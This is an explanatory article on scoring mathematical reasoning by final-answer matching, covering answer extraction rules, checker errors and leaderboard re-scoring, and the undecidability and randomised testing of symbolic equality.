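# Final-answer matching as ground truth in evaluating mathematical reasoning

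## How answer matching scores a mathematical solution

Answer matching is the usual way to score an AI model on mathematics. A benchmark (a fixed set of problems with a scoring rule) stores a short reference answer for each problem, such as a number, an expression or a set. The model writes a solution, and a program looks for the final answer in it and compares that answer with the reference. The solution scores 1 if the two agree and 0 if they do not. Nobody reads the argument leading to the answer. Researchers commonly call the reference answer the "ground truth", and many treat the percentage of matching answers as a measure of how well the model reasons, an interpretation that rests on several assumptions.

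### One problem, from question to score

The American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) is a three-hour contest for strong high-school students in the United States. Each paper has 15 problems, and every answer is an integer from 0 to 999. In Problem 4 of the first 2026 paper, contestants must count the integers up to 100 that equal a + b + ab for two different positive integers a and b.

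The solution in LIVE by Po-Shen Loh's *2026 AIME I Solutions* uses the identity a + b + ab = (a + 1)(b + 1) − 1. A number n can therefore be written as a + b + ab, with a and b different positive integers, exactly when n + 1 is the product of two different integers, each at least 2. As n runs from 1 to 100, n + 1 runs from 2 to 101. The 26 primes in that range have no such factorisation, and the four squares 4, 9, 25 and 49 factor only as a prime times itself. That leaves 100 − 26 − 4 = 70 values of n.

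*MathArena* (2025), the paper behind a project that tests language models on newly held contests, includes the prompt used for AIME problems. It has instructions to reason step by step, put the final answer in `\boxed{}`, and remember that the answer is an integer between 0 and 999. `\boxed{}` is a command in the typesetting language LaTeX that draws a frame around whatever is between its braces. A good response to Problem 4 works through the factorisations and ends with `\boxed{70}`.

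A rule-based checker, a program that follows fixed rules, then scores the response. It first extracts the answer by searching the response for the box and copying its contents, here the characters 70. It then normalises the answer, which means rewriting it in a standard form. This step matters even in this easy case because AIME answers have three digits by convention, and Areteem's *2026 AIME I Answer Key Released* (2026) lists the answer to Problem 4 as 070. The strings 70 and 070 differ, but a checker that drops leading zeros, or reads both strings as integers, finds the same number. Finally, the checker compares the answer with the reference. MathArena's checker converts the extracted LaTeX into an object in SymPy, an open-source computer algebra system, and tests whether that object is equivalent to the reference answer. This test is simple for integers but harder for expressions and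 sets. Here the two answers match, so the response scores 1.

A model's answers vary from run to run, so MathArena collects four responses to each problem and averages the scores. The two 2025 AIME papers contain 30 problems, so each model receives 120 scores of 0 or 1. OpenAI's o4-mini, at its high-effort setting, scored 91.7% (110 ones out of 120), with a 95% confidence interval of plus or minus 4.9 points. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), the project's later paper, gives the formula for the half-width: 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the observed share of ones and n is the number of responses. The formula assumes every score is correct, so the interval accounts for random variation between responses but not for a checker misreading an answer.

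Such a misreading can matter a good deal on a short contest. Inspect Evals' *AIME 2026* (2026), a ready-made test built on the 2026 exam papers, lists GPT-5 nano at 76.7%, or 23 of 30 problems. One mistaken verdict would move that score by 3.3 points. An early version of the scoring program crashed when a model used up its output allowance while still reasoning and returned nothing. Since May 2026 the program has marked empty responses as incorrect, so a 0 can mean either a wrong answer or no answer.

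### Where the practice came from

Contests of this kind already mark only the final answer. In Chen's (2025) *OTIS Mock AIME I 2026*, a practice paper in the AIME format, an entrant's score is the number of correct answers, with no partial credit. Two datasets from 2021 applied the same rule in a form that many later benchmarks for language models copied.

Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2021) introduced MATH, the earlier of the two, in *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset*. It contains 12,500 problems from high-school competitions, each with a worked solution that ends in a boxed answer. The box lets a program find the answer however much text surrounds it. They compared answers as strings, which required consistent formatting. They wrote probabilities as simplified fractions, polynomials in decreasing degree, and expressions in several variables in alphabetical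 order. They also treated 0.5 and 1/2 as the same, ignored spaces, made units optional, and allowed the factors of a polynomial in any order, so that 4(x + 1)(x − 1) matches 4(x − 1)(x + 1). They argued that these rules make each answer unique after normalisation, so exact matching can replace looser measures such as BLEU, which scores overlap in wording. They also saw an advantage in not needing a theorem prover, software that checks proofs in a formal language.

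OpenAI's GSM8K followed some months later. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) describes the dataset, which contains 8,500 commissioned grade-school word problems that take between two and eight steps of elementary arithmetic. According to OpenAI's notes on the data, the last line of each stored solution gives the numeric answer after the marker "####". The training library Oumi reprints one record in its documentation, in which Natalia sold clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May. The stored solution computes 48/2 = 24, then 48 + 24 = 72, and ends with "#### 72". In strict mode, Oumi's checker finds the last "####" followed by a number, removes any commas and dollar signs, and compares only that number, not the two lines of working.

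Later projects adopted MATH's scoring code as well as its method. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), a broad comparison of models across many tasks, scored MATH with code that matches the official implementation. AG2, a toolkit for building AI agents, has a function that finds the last boxed expression in a text, and its *math utils* documentation credits the MATH repository for it. *Pause and Reflect*, a paper from May 2026, still takes the last boxed expression and, if there is none, falls back on the phrase "The answer is" or on the last number in the text.

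Checkers also influence what models learn. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a common training method for mathematics, the model receives a reward whenever a checker accepts its answer. *Where the Verifier Fails* (Xin, 2026) describes the checker as a program that extracts a piece of text, normalises it and compares it. Each step is a design decision, and the paper warns that the program is "not a mathematical oracle".

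Final-answer matching spread mostly for practical reasons. MathArena tested 30 models on 149 problems for about $2,000 in fees to model providers, and a program could check the final answers to all but six of those problems. The other six came from the USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO), where contestants write proofs. Experts had to draw up a marking scheme for these, two judges graded each solution independently, and the project limited the exercise to ten models. Checking final answers by program requires no expert graders and gives the same verdict on the same text every time, and anyone with the code and the responses can run it again. Suitable problems are also easy to find, since *Beyond Benchmarks* notes that textbooks, online contests and research papers all supply questions with short answers. The format works for very difficult problems too, and FrontierMath, a private collection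 that requires research-level background, uses it. On a contest like the AIME, a blind guess succeeds only one time in a thousand, so a high score cannot come from blind guessing.

### A right answer and a right argument

Someone who reports a score may mean only that the model's final answers are right, or may be making the stronger claim that its reasoning is right. Reasoning is right when each step follows from what came before and the steps together establish the answer.

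In 2021, Cobbe and colleagues offered GSM8K as a probe of "informal reasoning ability". Hendrycks and colleagues wanted their MATH dataset, released the same year, to measure problem-solving, which they described as analysing a problem, picking good heuristics from a large stock and chaining them together. But the scoring programs tested only the final answer, which was the text after a marker in GSM8K and inside a box in MATH.

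Problem 4 shows that one of the two claims can be true when the other is false. Suppose a response drops the −1 and asserts that a + b + ab = (a + 1)(b + 1). It then counts the numbers from 1 to 100 that are products of two different integers, each at least 2. Excluding 1, the 25 primes below 100 and the four squares of primes gives 100 − 1 − 25 − 4 = 70. This final answer is correct, but the identity is false and the response has counted the wrong numbers. It includes 6, which no choice of a and b produces, and leaves out 5, which is 1 + 2 + 1 × 2. Answer matching still gives it the same score of 1 as the sound solution. The totals agree because the correct count runs from 2 to 101, so it excludes the prime 101 instead of 1.

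*MathArena* raises a related complaint, that models may reach correct answers by pattern recognition or brute-force enumeration instead of genuine mathematical reasoning. These two cases should be treated differently, because exhaustive enumeration is valid reasoning. A response that tries every pair with a + b + ab no greater than 100 and lists the results has proved that the answer is 70, even if the method is clumsy and not what the examiners hoped to see. Extrapolating from a few small cases doesn't prove the answer.

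Answer matching also gives a solution with one small error the same score as a blank page. Hendrycks and colleagues gave 20 MATH problems to a three-time gold medallist of the International Mathematical Olympiad, who had an hour and no calculator. The medallist solved 18 and missed the other two because of small arithmetic errors.

Because answer matching ignores the working, the GSM8K and MATH teams could use it to compare models that wrote out a solution with models that gave the answer straight away. A score based on the quality of the written argument could not have covered both. In the GSM8K experiments, a 6-billion-parameter model's score fell from 20.6% to 5.2% when it had to answer without intermediate steps, whereas the models that Hendrycks and colleagues tested on MATH scored higher without them.

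### Names for a checker's mistakes

The checker can misjudge even whether the final answer is right. A checker false negative is a correct final answer that the checker rejects, and a checker false positive is a wrong one that it accepts. The invented counts below, for 120 responses, show how the terms relate.

| | Checker accepts | Checker rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer correct | 96 | 4 (checker false negatives) | 100 |
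| Final answer wrong | 1 (checker false positive) | 19 | 20 |
| Total | 97 | 23 | 120 |

Recall is the share of correct answers that the checker accepts, here 96 out of 100, or 96%. Precision is the share of accepted answers that are correct, here 96 out of 97, or about 99%. The benchmark would report a score of 97/120, or 80.8%, for a model whose true score is 100/120, or 83.3%. If the checker had accepted three more wrong answers, the benchmark would have reported the true score despite eight mistaken verdicts. An accurate average is therefore poor evidence that the individual verdicts are accurate, and a developer who uses those verdicts as training rewards needs each one to be accurate.

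It also matters which models the mistakes affect. *Beyond Benchmarks* distinguishes a noisy measure from a biased one. A checker that errs equally often for every model and still beats guessing preserves their ranking in expectation, though it narrows the gaps between their scores. But if one model regularly writes its answers in a form the checker cannot read, that model ranks lower than it should, even when the checker is right about nearly every response.

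"False positive" has two meanings in this literature. Cobbe and colleagues used it for a solution that reaches the correct final answer through flawed reasoning, while Xin uses it for a wrong answer that the checker accepts. The response that dropped the −1 is a false positive only in the first sense, because its final answer, 70, is correct. "Correct answer with invalid reasoning" is a longer but less ambiguous name for such a response. "Verifier" also has two meanings. Cobbe and colleagues used it for a trained model that estimates whether a solution is correct, and Xin uses it for the rule-based checker.

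### The four premises

To conclude from a match that a model reasoned correctly, one has to grant four things.

1. **The extracted text is the model's answer.** The program has copied out, in full, what the response gives as its result. A response to Problem 4 might box the 26 primes along the way, and a program that picks up that box has graded something the model never offered as its answer.

2. **The checker's verdict is mathematical equality.** The checker accepts when the extracted answer and the reference answer stand for the same mathematical object, and only then. It must pass 70 against 070 and refuse 71.

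3. **The reference answer is correct and complete.** The stored answer is right for the problem as the model sees it, and where several answers are right the reference allows for all of them. Had someone lost the word "distinct" while copying Problem 4 into a dataset, the squares of primes would count too and the correct answer would be 74. A benchmark that still stored 70 would fail every model that solved the problem as printed.

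4. **A correct final answer shows valid reasoning.** A model that arrives at the right result has done so by an argument that establishes it.

If extraction and comparison are accurate and the reference is sound, a match shows that the final answer is right, which is enough for someone who only needs the number. Engineers can inspect and repair all three, since they are properties of a program and a data file. The fourth premise is about the relation between an answer and the argument for it, and fixing the checker or the answer key can't make it true. Even a flawless checker and key would give full marks to the response that dropped the −1.

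## Extracting the final answer from a response

The first premise is that the text a checker extracts is the answer the model gave. A person can usually find the answer in a solution easily, but a program can only search for patterns in the text, and models do not always write their answers in those patterns.

### The rules in use

The usual extraction rules take the contents of the last `\boxed{}`, the text after a fixed phrase or marker, or the last number in the response. Many projects combine these rules in a fallback chain, trying the next rule if one finds nothing.

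The choice of extraction rule can affect a score more than the choice of model. In *Inference for Reasoning Models*, Verma (2026) ran Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, once on the 1,319 GSM8K test problems and applied three extraction rules to the same saved responses. Taking the last number gave a score of 90.37%, and taking the number after "####" gave 87.87%. A looser rule, which searched for phrases such as "answer is" or a closing equals sign before falling back on the last number, gave 54.59% because it often picked up intermediate arithmetic. The last-number rule did well here because every GSM8K answer is a single number and solutions tend to end on it, but it could not extract an interval or a matrix.

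A chain of extraction rules can also work differently for different models. *In LLM Reasoning, there is Irrationality on top of Value Misalignment* (Qian and He, 2026) asked three models to finish with "####" and the answer, then tried that marker, a box, the phrase "the answer is" and the last number, in that order. The marker yielded an answer for 99.9% of the responses from Tülu-3-8B but only 1.6% of those from Llama-3.1-8B. For Llama, 76.3% of the answers came from the last-number rule, so different rules extracted most of the two models' answers.

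### Responses that break the rules

The invented endings below all belong to responses to Problem 4 of the 2026 AIME, where the correct answer is 70.

| How the response ends | Last box | "The final answer is" | Last number |
|---|---|---|---|
| No box: "So 70 of the integers up to 100 work." | nothing | nothing | 100 |
| Two boxes: "The count is `\boxed{70}`, which leaves out `\boxed{30}`." | 30 | nothing | 30 |
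| Revised: "The final answer is 74. No, squares of primes fail too, so `\boxed{70}`." | 70 | 74 | 70 |
| Cut off: "From these 100 values I remove the 26" | nothing | nothing | 26 |

A response without a boxed answer fails to follow instructions only if the prompt asked for a box. Otherwise, the evaluator is relying on an unstated convention. Qian and He asked for a box on MATH, but 27.7% of Llama-3.1-8B's responses had none, compared with 2.6% of Qwen2.5-7B's. They marked all of these wrong, which gave Llama a score of 47.0%. If the other verdicts were right, between 47.0% and 74.7% of Llama's responses reached the correct answer. In a later experiment on 500 problems, they ended the prompt with "Final answer:" and an already opened box for the model to fill in. With the same length limit, about 1% of Llama's answers were unreadable.

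When a response contains two boxes, the model is at fault if it boxed a side result, as in the table. Fault is less clear when a problem has two solutions and the model boxes each separately. The last-box rule then extracts only one of them, and an instruction to box "the final answer" doesn't specify how to write two. The scorer in *Can Computation from Earlier Problems Help LLMs Solve New Ones?* (2026) takes the last box and, on integer problems, rejects an answer that contains several candidates.

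A model may legitimately revise its answer, so a checker that returns the abandoned one is wrong. This mistake can also cause a wrong answer to be marked correct. In *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) found a response that mentioned −2 along the way and ended with "Final answer: 1". The reference was −2, and their rule-based checker accepted the response. Using a language model to extract the answer doesn't fully remove the problem. *LogicSkills* (2026), a formal logic benchmark, used one, and an audit of 100 cases found a clear error in which the extractor missed a change made midway through a response. People read only 15 of the cases, most of them flagged by another model or chosen at random, so the audit may have missed other errors.

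When responses are cut off by a length limit, the cause is often the evaluator's settings rather than the model. Verma varied only the limit, which is measured in tokens, the word fragments that models write. With a limit of 8 tokens, Qwen3-8B scored 0.08% on GSM8K, or one problem in 1,319. At 256 tokens, 59.2% of its responses reached the limit and the score was 51.55%. At 1,024 tokens, 0.2% did and the score was 93.18%. Sometimes the cause is the model. Jo, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Finding Answers in Thought Matters*, allowed 4,096 tokens on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and between 2.8% and 6.8% of responses never finished reasoning, mainly because the models had started repeating themselves.

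A checker can fail to extract a fraction written in LaTeX but not marked as mathematics, even when the response follows the prompt exactly. Suppose the prompt asks for a last line beginning "Answer:" and the model writes `Answer: \frac{3}{4}`, without dollar signs or a box. A rule that takes the last number in the response returns 4. *Scorer Choice in Math Reasoning Evaluation* (2026), a blog post by developers of a training method for language models, reports that Math-Verify, a widely used open-source checker, returns nothing at its default settings. Outside marked LaTeX, Math-Verify looks only for digits and arithmetic signs, so it would find a plain 3/4 but not `\frac{3}{4}`. It would also miss a word such as "north", which is the correct answer to one problem.

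Automatic grading can record an option letter the model didn't choose, or reject the correct letter when the model gives it. Jo and colleagues show a response that gave an option's text when the question required its letter. One of their rules searched for the last single capital letter and returned C, which was a unit in that text, so it recorded a choice the model hadn't made. In *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?*, Munjal, Christophe and colleagues (2026) tried two checkers, and both rejected the correct answer "C" when the reference was `\text{(C)}`.

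### Re-scoring 3,751 models

Failures like these distorted a major public ranking. Hugging Face ran the Open LLM Leaderboard, which compared openly available language models on several tests, including MATH-Hard, the 1,324 problems at the highest difficulty level of MATH. The prompt showed five worked examples, each ending with the words "Final answer is", the answer, and "I hope it is correct." A model had to end its response the same way. Hugging Face's *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (February 2025) reported the results of replacing the leaderboard's answer checker and re-scoring all 3,751 submitted models.

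The old checker failed at each stage. It extracted nothing from a response that concluded "he has `\boxed{5}` cars", because the response lacked the phrase it required. When a response did use the phrase, the checker often could not convert the answer into a mathematical object. It could not read intervals, matrices or "100%", and it reduced the equation 2x + 4y + z − 19 = 0 to the number 0. In the comparison stage, it rejected some correctly read answers that were equal to the reference.

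With Math-Verify, the average model gained 61 solved problems, or 4.66 percentage points, but the gains varied widely. Qwen models' scores more than doubled. DeepSeek models' scores almost tripled because these models usually put their answers in boxes that the old checker couldn't read. Nvidia's AceMath models moved to the top of the MATH-Hard ranking, followed directly by Qwen derivatives. On the overall leaderboard, which averaged in the other tests, the top four stayed the same, but many models rose 200 places or more.

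The old ranking was therefore biased as well as noisy, since it penalised particular model families for how they wrote. The re-scoring is weaker evidence about extraction alone, because Hugging Face changed extraction, conversion and comparison together. Algebra scores rose most, by 8.27 points, which Hugging Face attributed to better handling of sets and matrices. A higher score isn't necessarily more accurate, since a more permissive checker can also accept more wrong answers.

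### A swing of nearly 80 points

*Scorer Choice in Math Reasoning Evaluation*, published in May 2026, separates the stages more clearly. It used Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B as "base" models, meaning before the study's own further training, and sampled eight responses to each problem in MATH-500 (500 problems from MATH) and the 2024 and 2025 AIME. The prompt asked for a last line beginning "Answer:", but Qwen3's developers had trained it to end with a boxed answer, and it often did so anyway.

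Three checkers scored the same responses. The first looked only for the "Answer:" line and compared strings after some normalisation. The second added the boxed answer as a fallback. The third, Math-Verify, finds boxed answers and tests symbolic equality.

| Model and test | "Answer:" line only | With box fallback | Math-Verify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, MATH-500 | 18.55% | 78.15% | 96.35% |
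| Qwen3-8B, AIME 2024 | 5.00% | 73.33% | 75.83% |
| Qwen3-8B, AIME 2025 | 2.92% | 65.42% | 66.67% |
| Qwen3-14B, MATH-500 | 35.05% | 71.73% | 94.53% |
| Qwen3-14B, AIME 2024 | 2.08% | 76.67% | 80.00% |
| Qwen3-14B, AIME 2025 | 2.92% | 68.75% | 70.42% |

For Qwen3-8B on MATH-500, the total swing is 77.8 points, which the post rounds to 80. Reading the boxed answer accounts for 59.6 of them. The post attributes the other 18.2 to symbolic comparison, but Math-Verify also extracts answers by its own rules, so that step changes both extraction and comparison. The AIME rows offer a rough check because their answers are integers, which rarely need symbolic comparison. The last step adds only 1.3 to 3.3 points there, so most of the 18.2 points on MATH-500 probably come from comparison, though perhaps not all.

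Training Qwen3-8B to write more concisely also changed how it presented answers. Its MATH-500 score rose from 18.55% to 84.97% by the first checker but fell from 96.35% to 93.00% by Math-Verify. Many of the new responses gave an "Answer:" line and no box. Putting the text of that line in a box and rerunning Math-Verify recovered 129 of 4,000 responses, or 3.23 points, almost the whole apparent loss.

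Such results depend on the setting. In an earlier experiment, *Answer Format Sensitivity in Qwen3 Math Reasoning Evaluation*, an overlapping team (Sang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) used a similar "Answer:" prompt but switched off Qwen3's extended reasoning. Only 9.5% of Qwen3-8B's responses had a correct answer in a box that the extractor did not read, far fewer than the later post found. The share was 18.1% for the 4-billion-parameter model and 2.7% for the 32-billion-parameter one. Even with these answers credited, the models scored well below their results with a prompt that asked for a box. The "Answer:" instruction may have made them reason worse, but the two conditions also used different tests of equality, so the checker may account for some of the remaining gap.

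### Whether a format error is a mathematical error

Before the re-scoring, the leaderboard's maintainers had defended the strict rule. In *Re-evaluate Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct*, a user named ChuckMcSneed asked why that model scored so low on MATH. The maintainers replied that it had not used the required phrase, so its answers did not count even when the mathematics was right. They expected a capable model to learn the format from the five examples in the prompt. In their view, the test measured both mathematics and learning from examples, and heavy instruction tuning (training a model to follow requests) had weakened the second ability in some models. They were considering a looser rule to focus on mathematics.

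Strictness also has a practical justification, because software that calls a model has to read the model's output and can't use an answer it can't read, however good the working. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) counts unreadable answers as wrong on similar grounds, since they partly reflect how well a model follows instructions in the language of the test. Its own data weaken that argument. Extraction failed on 97.99% of Gemma-3-4B's Korean responses and 13.33% of its English ones, which looked like a deficit in Korean. After the researchers improved their Korean extraction rules, the failure rate was below 15% for every model, so most of Gemma-3-4B's Korean answers had been readable from the start.

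The main objection to strict answer extraction is that readers take a mathematics score to measure mathematical ability. Munjal and colleagues compared Qwen3-14B with its base version on MATH-500, counting a problem as solved if any of 20 attempts succeeded. The base version led by 10.8 points under the standard checker but by 0.8 points under Math-Verify. Someone reading only the first result might conclude that instruction tuning had damaged the model's mathematical ability. Format rules can also be arbitrary. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) describes a multiple-choice problem that required models to write the letter of their answer five times. Two responses found the right option, E, which had the value 14, but one boxed 14 and the other wrote eight Es. Neither followed the instruction, yet the benchmark's labels treated the first as better.

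However, a response that lacks the required format can also fail mathematically. In *HARDMath2* (2025), an applied mathematics benchmark, DeepSeek-R1 never boxed a final answer, and the researchers left it out of their results. They found that it rarely ran out of tokens but often replaced parts of expressions with ellipses and never restored them. Even a better extractor could not have recovered a complete answer from those responses.

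When an evaluation is meant to measure reasoning, an unreadable answer is missing data, and marking it wrong is an assumption. Format failures should therefore be reported separately. *More Accurate or More Efficient?* (2026) labels wrong answers, extraction failures and crashes separately but counts them all as incorrect in its accuracy figure. Evaluations should also count responses that follow the required format separately from those the parser can read. In *Task presentation and execution paths shape LLM mathematical performance* (2026), all 792 responses in the main experiment followed the format, but the parser could read only 789 as mathematics.

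### Asking for the answer separately

An evaluator can ask the model for its answer again instead of searching through the solution. When MathArena's parser finds a formatting error, it prompts the model to restate its answer in the expected form. A language model then judges the answers as well, and people review every case where it disagrees with the parser. *Beyond Benchmarks* reports such disagreements for fewer than 1% of answers.

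Jo and colleagues extract the answer from every response with a second call to the model. They give the model the problem and its own reasoning, add the word "Answer:", and let it complete the line. With this method Qwen3-32B scored 95.0% on GSM8K, against 93.5% with the best hand-written rule, although Qwen3-8B did slightly better with a rule. The second call can choose an answer that the first response never reached. When Jo and colleagues had Qwen3-8B finish the MMLU responses of a weaker model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the score was 72.5%, compared with 68.8% when the weaker model finished its own. Part of that difference may come from the stronger model's knowledge.

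With structured submission, the model submits its answer separately from its reasoning, so a stray box or an abandoned guess in the reasoning cannot be mistaken for the answer. In Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, the model can reason and run Python code within a token limit. It then submits the code of a function called `answer()`, which takes no input and returns an object of a type named in the prompt, such as an integer or a SymPy expression. The function has 30 seconds to run. If the model reaches 660,000 tokens without submitting, it must submit in its next message, and at 1,000,000 tokens the conversation ends. A model that has submitted nothing scores zero.

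Lee and colleagues found that asking open-weight models to write whole solutions in formats such as JSON lowered their accuracy, though most recent closed models lost little or nothing. On MATH-500, the average loss was 10.1 points with rule-based extraction and 6.6 when a language model judged the answers, so about a third of the measured loss came from the extraction rules. Letting the models reason freely and format the result in a second step recovered most of the real loss.

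A model that finds the right number gets no credit if the function it submits crashes or runs too long. The stated type also reveals a little about the answer. The stored answer can be wrong too, and Epoch AI's 2026 revision addressed errors in 42% of FrontierMath's problems. The model must explain its reasoning before it submits, but the score depends only on the returned object. The scorer must check that object for mathematical equivalence, because two SymPy expressions can look different and still denote the same number.

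## Deciding whether two answers are equal

The second premise is that a checker accepts a final answer if and only if it equals the reference answer. This is almost always easy to check for AIME answers, which are integers, but a formula can be written correctly in infinitely many ways, and no program can recognise them all. Testing for equal value may also not be enough, because a question can ask for the answer in a particular form.

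### Strings, numbers and algebra

Suppose the reference answer to a geometry problem is √(12a² + 9b²)/6, where a and b are real numbers, and a model boxes √(4a² + 3b²)/(2√3). These expressions are equal. Checkers can confirm this in three ways, usually starting with the one that takes the least compute.

String comparison fails here even after spaces and fractions are normalised, because the numbers under the roots differ. Comparing structure is slightly more lenient because it matches a + b with b + a. SymPy's `==` operator compares structure, which SymPy's tutorial distinguishes from testing mathematical equality.

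Numerical comparison substitutes numbers for the variables in both answers and checks that the results agree within a tolerance. At a = b = 1, the reference is √21/6 and the response is √7/(2√3), both 0.763763. One point is not enough, because the wrong answer √7·a/(2√3) also gives 0.763763 there. At a = 2 and b = 1, the correct expressions both give 1.258306 and the wrong one gives 1.527525.

Symbolic comparison parses both answers into algebraic objects, subtracts one from the other, simplifies the difference and tests whether it is zero:

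1. The difference is √(12a² + 9b²)/6 − √(4a² + 3b²)/(2√3).
2. Since 12a² + 9b² = 3(4a² + 3b²), the first term equals √3·√(4a² + 3b²)/6.
3. Taking out the common factor leaves √(4a² + 3b²) · (√3/6 − 1/(2√3)).
4. Multiplying the top and bottom of 1/(2√3) by √3 gives √3/6, so the bracket is zero and so is the difference.

According to Hugging Face's documentation, *Math-Verify*, the checker used to re-score the Open LLM Leaderboard, first compares normalised strings, then structure. If the answers are numeric, it compares their values to a set precision and also tries to simplify their difference to zero. Sets, matrices and inequalities have their own rules. A match at any stage is enough, so a later stage can accept a correct answer that an earlier one missed but can't reverse a wrong acceptance.

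Some checkers test equality numerically even when the answers contain variables. Elimelech, Shalyt and Kaminer (2026), in *Catch It Where It Happens*, check equations in a model's reasoning while the model is still writing. They use SymPy to evaluate both sides at sampled values, which takes 22 to 25 milliseconds of processor time per check. They chose this method because simplification can be slow or fail, and they note that agreement at the sampled values is not a proof. ASyMOB, a benchmark of symbolic mathematics, grades final answers by the same procedure.

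### What no checker can decide

In 1968 the mathematician Daniel Richardson proved that no algorithm can always determine whether an expression from a certain class equals zero for every value of its variable x. Weisstein's *Richardson's Theorem* defines the class as all expressions that can be built from the rational numbers, π, ln 2, x, and the sine, exponential and absolute value functions, using addition, multiplication and composition (putting one expression inside another). Two expressions are equal exactly when their difference is zero, so no algorithm can always determine whether two expressions from this class are equal either.

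Poonen (2012), in *Undecidable problems*, sketches a modern proof and points out that automatic homework graders run into this problem. The proof starts from polynomial equations in whole numbers. Yuri Matiyasevich's theorem of 1970 implies that, for a certain polynomial p(t, x₁, …, xₙ), no algorithm can tell for which integers a the equation p(a, x₁, …, xₙ) = 0 has an integer solution. For each a, one can then define a function of real variables:

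L = −2 + 4p² + G · (sin² πx₁ + … + sin² πxₙ)

Here G is a positive polynomial that grows very quickly. The sine terms vanish only where every x is an integer. At an integer solution p is also zero, so L = −2. If there is no integer solution, 4p² is at least 4 at every integer point, and a suitable G keeps L above 1 everywhere else. The equation therefore has no integer solution exactly when L is never negative, which is the same as |L| and L being the same function. A checker that could always compare |L| with L could identify the equations with integer solutions, which Matiyasevich's theorem rules out. A further substitution reduces the many variables to one.

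This argument depends on the absolute value. Without it, Richardson's theorem shows only that no algorithm can always decide whether E < 0. According to *Symbolic Mathematical Computation 1965–1975* (2025), a history of the field, his use of it was a little controversial at the time. The objection matters less for a mathematics checker, because a checker has to handle square roots anyway, and √(x²) = |x| for every real x.

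The theorem shows that no program can judge every pair correctly and always finish. It doesn't show how often a checker will fail on ordinary answers. SymPy's tutorial, which cites the theorem, says that subtracting one expression from the other and simplifying the result to see if it is zero works quite well for most common expressions.

Many benchmark answers are constants, with no variables, which makes equality easier to decide. Chow's *What is a closed-form number?* describes Richardson's procedure for deciding whether a number built with exponentials, logarithms and roots of equations is zero. If the procedure stops, its result is correct, but the guarantee that it always stops depends on Schanuel's conjecture, which rules out accidental identities between exponentials. Poonen illustrates the difficulty with the sum e^(e^r) + e^s + t. In 2012, nobody knew how to decide for which rational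 r, s and t this sum is zero. *Calcium* (2020), a paper on software for exact arithmetic, says that apparently nobody had implemented Richardson's procedure in full.

Alfred Tarski showed that statements about real numbers are decidable if they use only addition, multiplication and order. His method covers polynomials and the square-root pair above, since y = √u means that y² = u and y is not negative.

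### Testing polynomials at random points

Two polynomials are equal if they have the same coefficients after expansion, but expansion can take too long. STACK, a system that marks students' mathematics online with the algebra program Maxima, has to compare answers such as (x − a)⁶⁰⁰⁰ and (a − x)⁶⁰⁰⁰. These are equal, but expanding them is much too slow for assessment, according to STACK's *Equivalence answer tests* documentation.

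Random evaluation avoids the expansion and has a known limit on its error. Let f be the difference between two unequal polynomials, with total degree d. Choose a value for each variable independently and uniformly from a finite set S. The Schwartz–Zippel lemma, in the form given by *Simple generators of rational function fields* (2026), is that

Pr[f = 0 at the chosen point] ≤ d/|S|

where |S| is the number of elements in S. Suppose the reference is (x − a)⁶⁰⁰⁰ and a response has one wrong sign, (x − a)⁵⁹⁹⁹(x + a). The difference has degree 6,000. If the checker draws x and a from the integers between 1 and a billion, the chance that it wrongly accepts is at most 6,000/10⁹, or six in a million. A second independent draw lowers the bound to 3.6 × 10⁻¹¹. The actual risk is smaller still, because this difference simplifies to −2a(x − a)⁵⁹⁹⁹, which is zero only when the two draws coincide. That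 happens once in a billion.

The test can accept a wrong answer but never rejects a correct one, because equal polynomials agree at every point. It needs exact arithmetic, and the numbers in this example can have 54,000 digits. A checker that uses floating-point numbers and a tolerance loses the guarantee. The lemma doesn't apply directly to expressions with roots or sines, although a little algebra sometimes helps. For example, the two square-root expressions are never negative, so they are equal if their squares are, and both squares are the polynomial a²/3 + b²/4.

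### Failed simplifications and misleading numbers

When a difference simplifies to zero, the two answers are equal, provided that each rewriting step was valid for the values in question. When it doesn't, the program may simply lack the right rule. STACK's documentation gives an example from Cardano's *Ars Magna*:

∛(√108 + 10) − ∛(√108 − 10) = 2

STACK's usual equivalence test cannot establish that ∛(√108 + 10) − ∛(√108 − 10) = 2, although the proof is short once one knows which cubes to expand. Since √108 = 6√3, expanding (√3 + 1)³ gives √108 + 10, and expanding (√3 − 1)³ gives √108 − 10. The two cube roots are therefore √3 + 1 and √3 − 1, and their difference is 2.

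Stronger simplification can make some comparisons impractical. STACK compares sets by their written form, so it treats {−√2/√3} and {−2/√6} as different although both contain the same number. Maxima's `radcan` command would give the two the same form, but STACK's developers don't apply it automatically because it would also expand (x − a)⁶⁰⁰⁰ and stall the system. They recommend adding a numerical test where the answer is a number. SymPy's *Development Tips* likewise suggests a second function, `equals`, when a difference looks like zero but doesn't simplify to it.

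A comparison can end in "equal", "different" or "undecided", but a benchmark scores each answer as only 1 or 0. Many checkers record an undecided pair as wrong. Elimelech and colleagues instead use four outcomes: the equation holds, it fails, the program cannot evaluate it, or time runs out. Only a failed equation prompts a correction. An evaluator could similarly mark a final answer wrong only when the comparison finds a difference, and send undecided pairs to a person or an answer judge.

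Numerical tests have different weaknesses. The expression √(x²) − x is zero for positive x but not for negative x, so a checker that samples only positive values will accept √(x²) as equal to x. If the problem states that x is positive, that is correct, and a checker that also samples negative values will wrongly reject the answer. Complex numbers cause a similar problem because every nonzero number has two square roots and software has to pick one. The chosen root jumps when the input crosses a line called a branch cut. For example, √a·√b equals √(ab) for all positive a and b, but when a = b = −1, √a·√b is −1 and √(ab) is 1.

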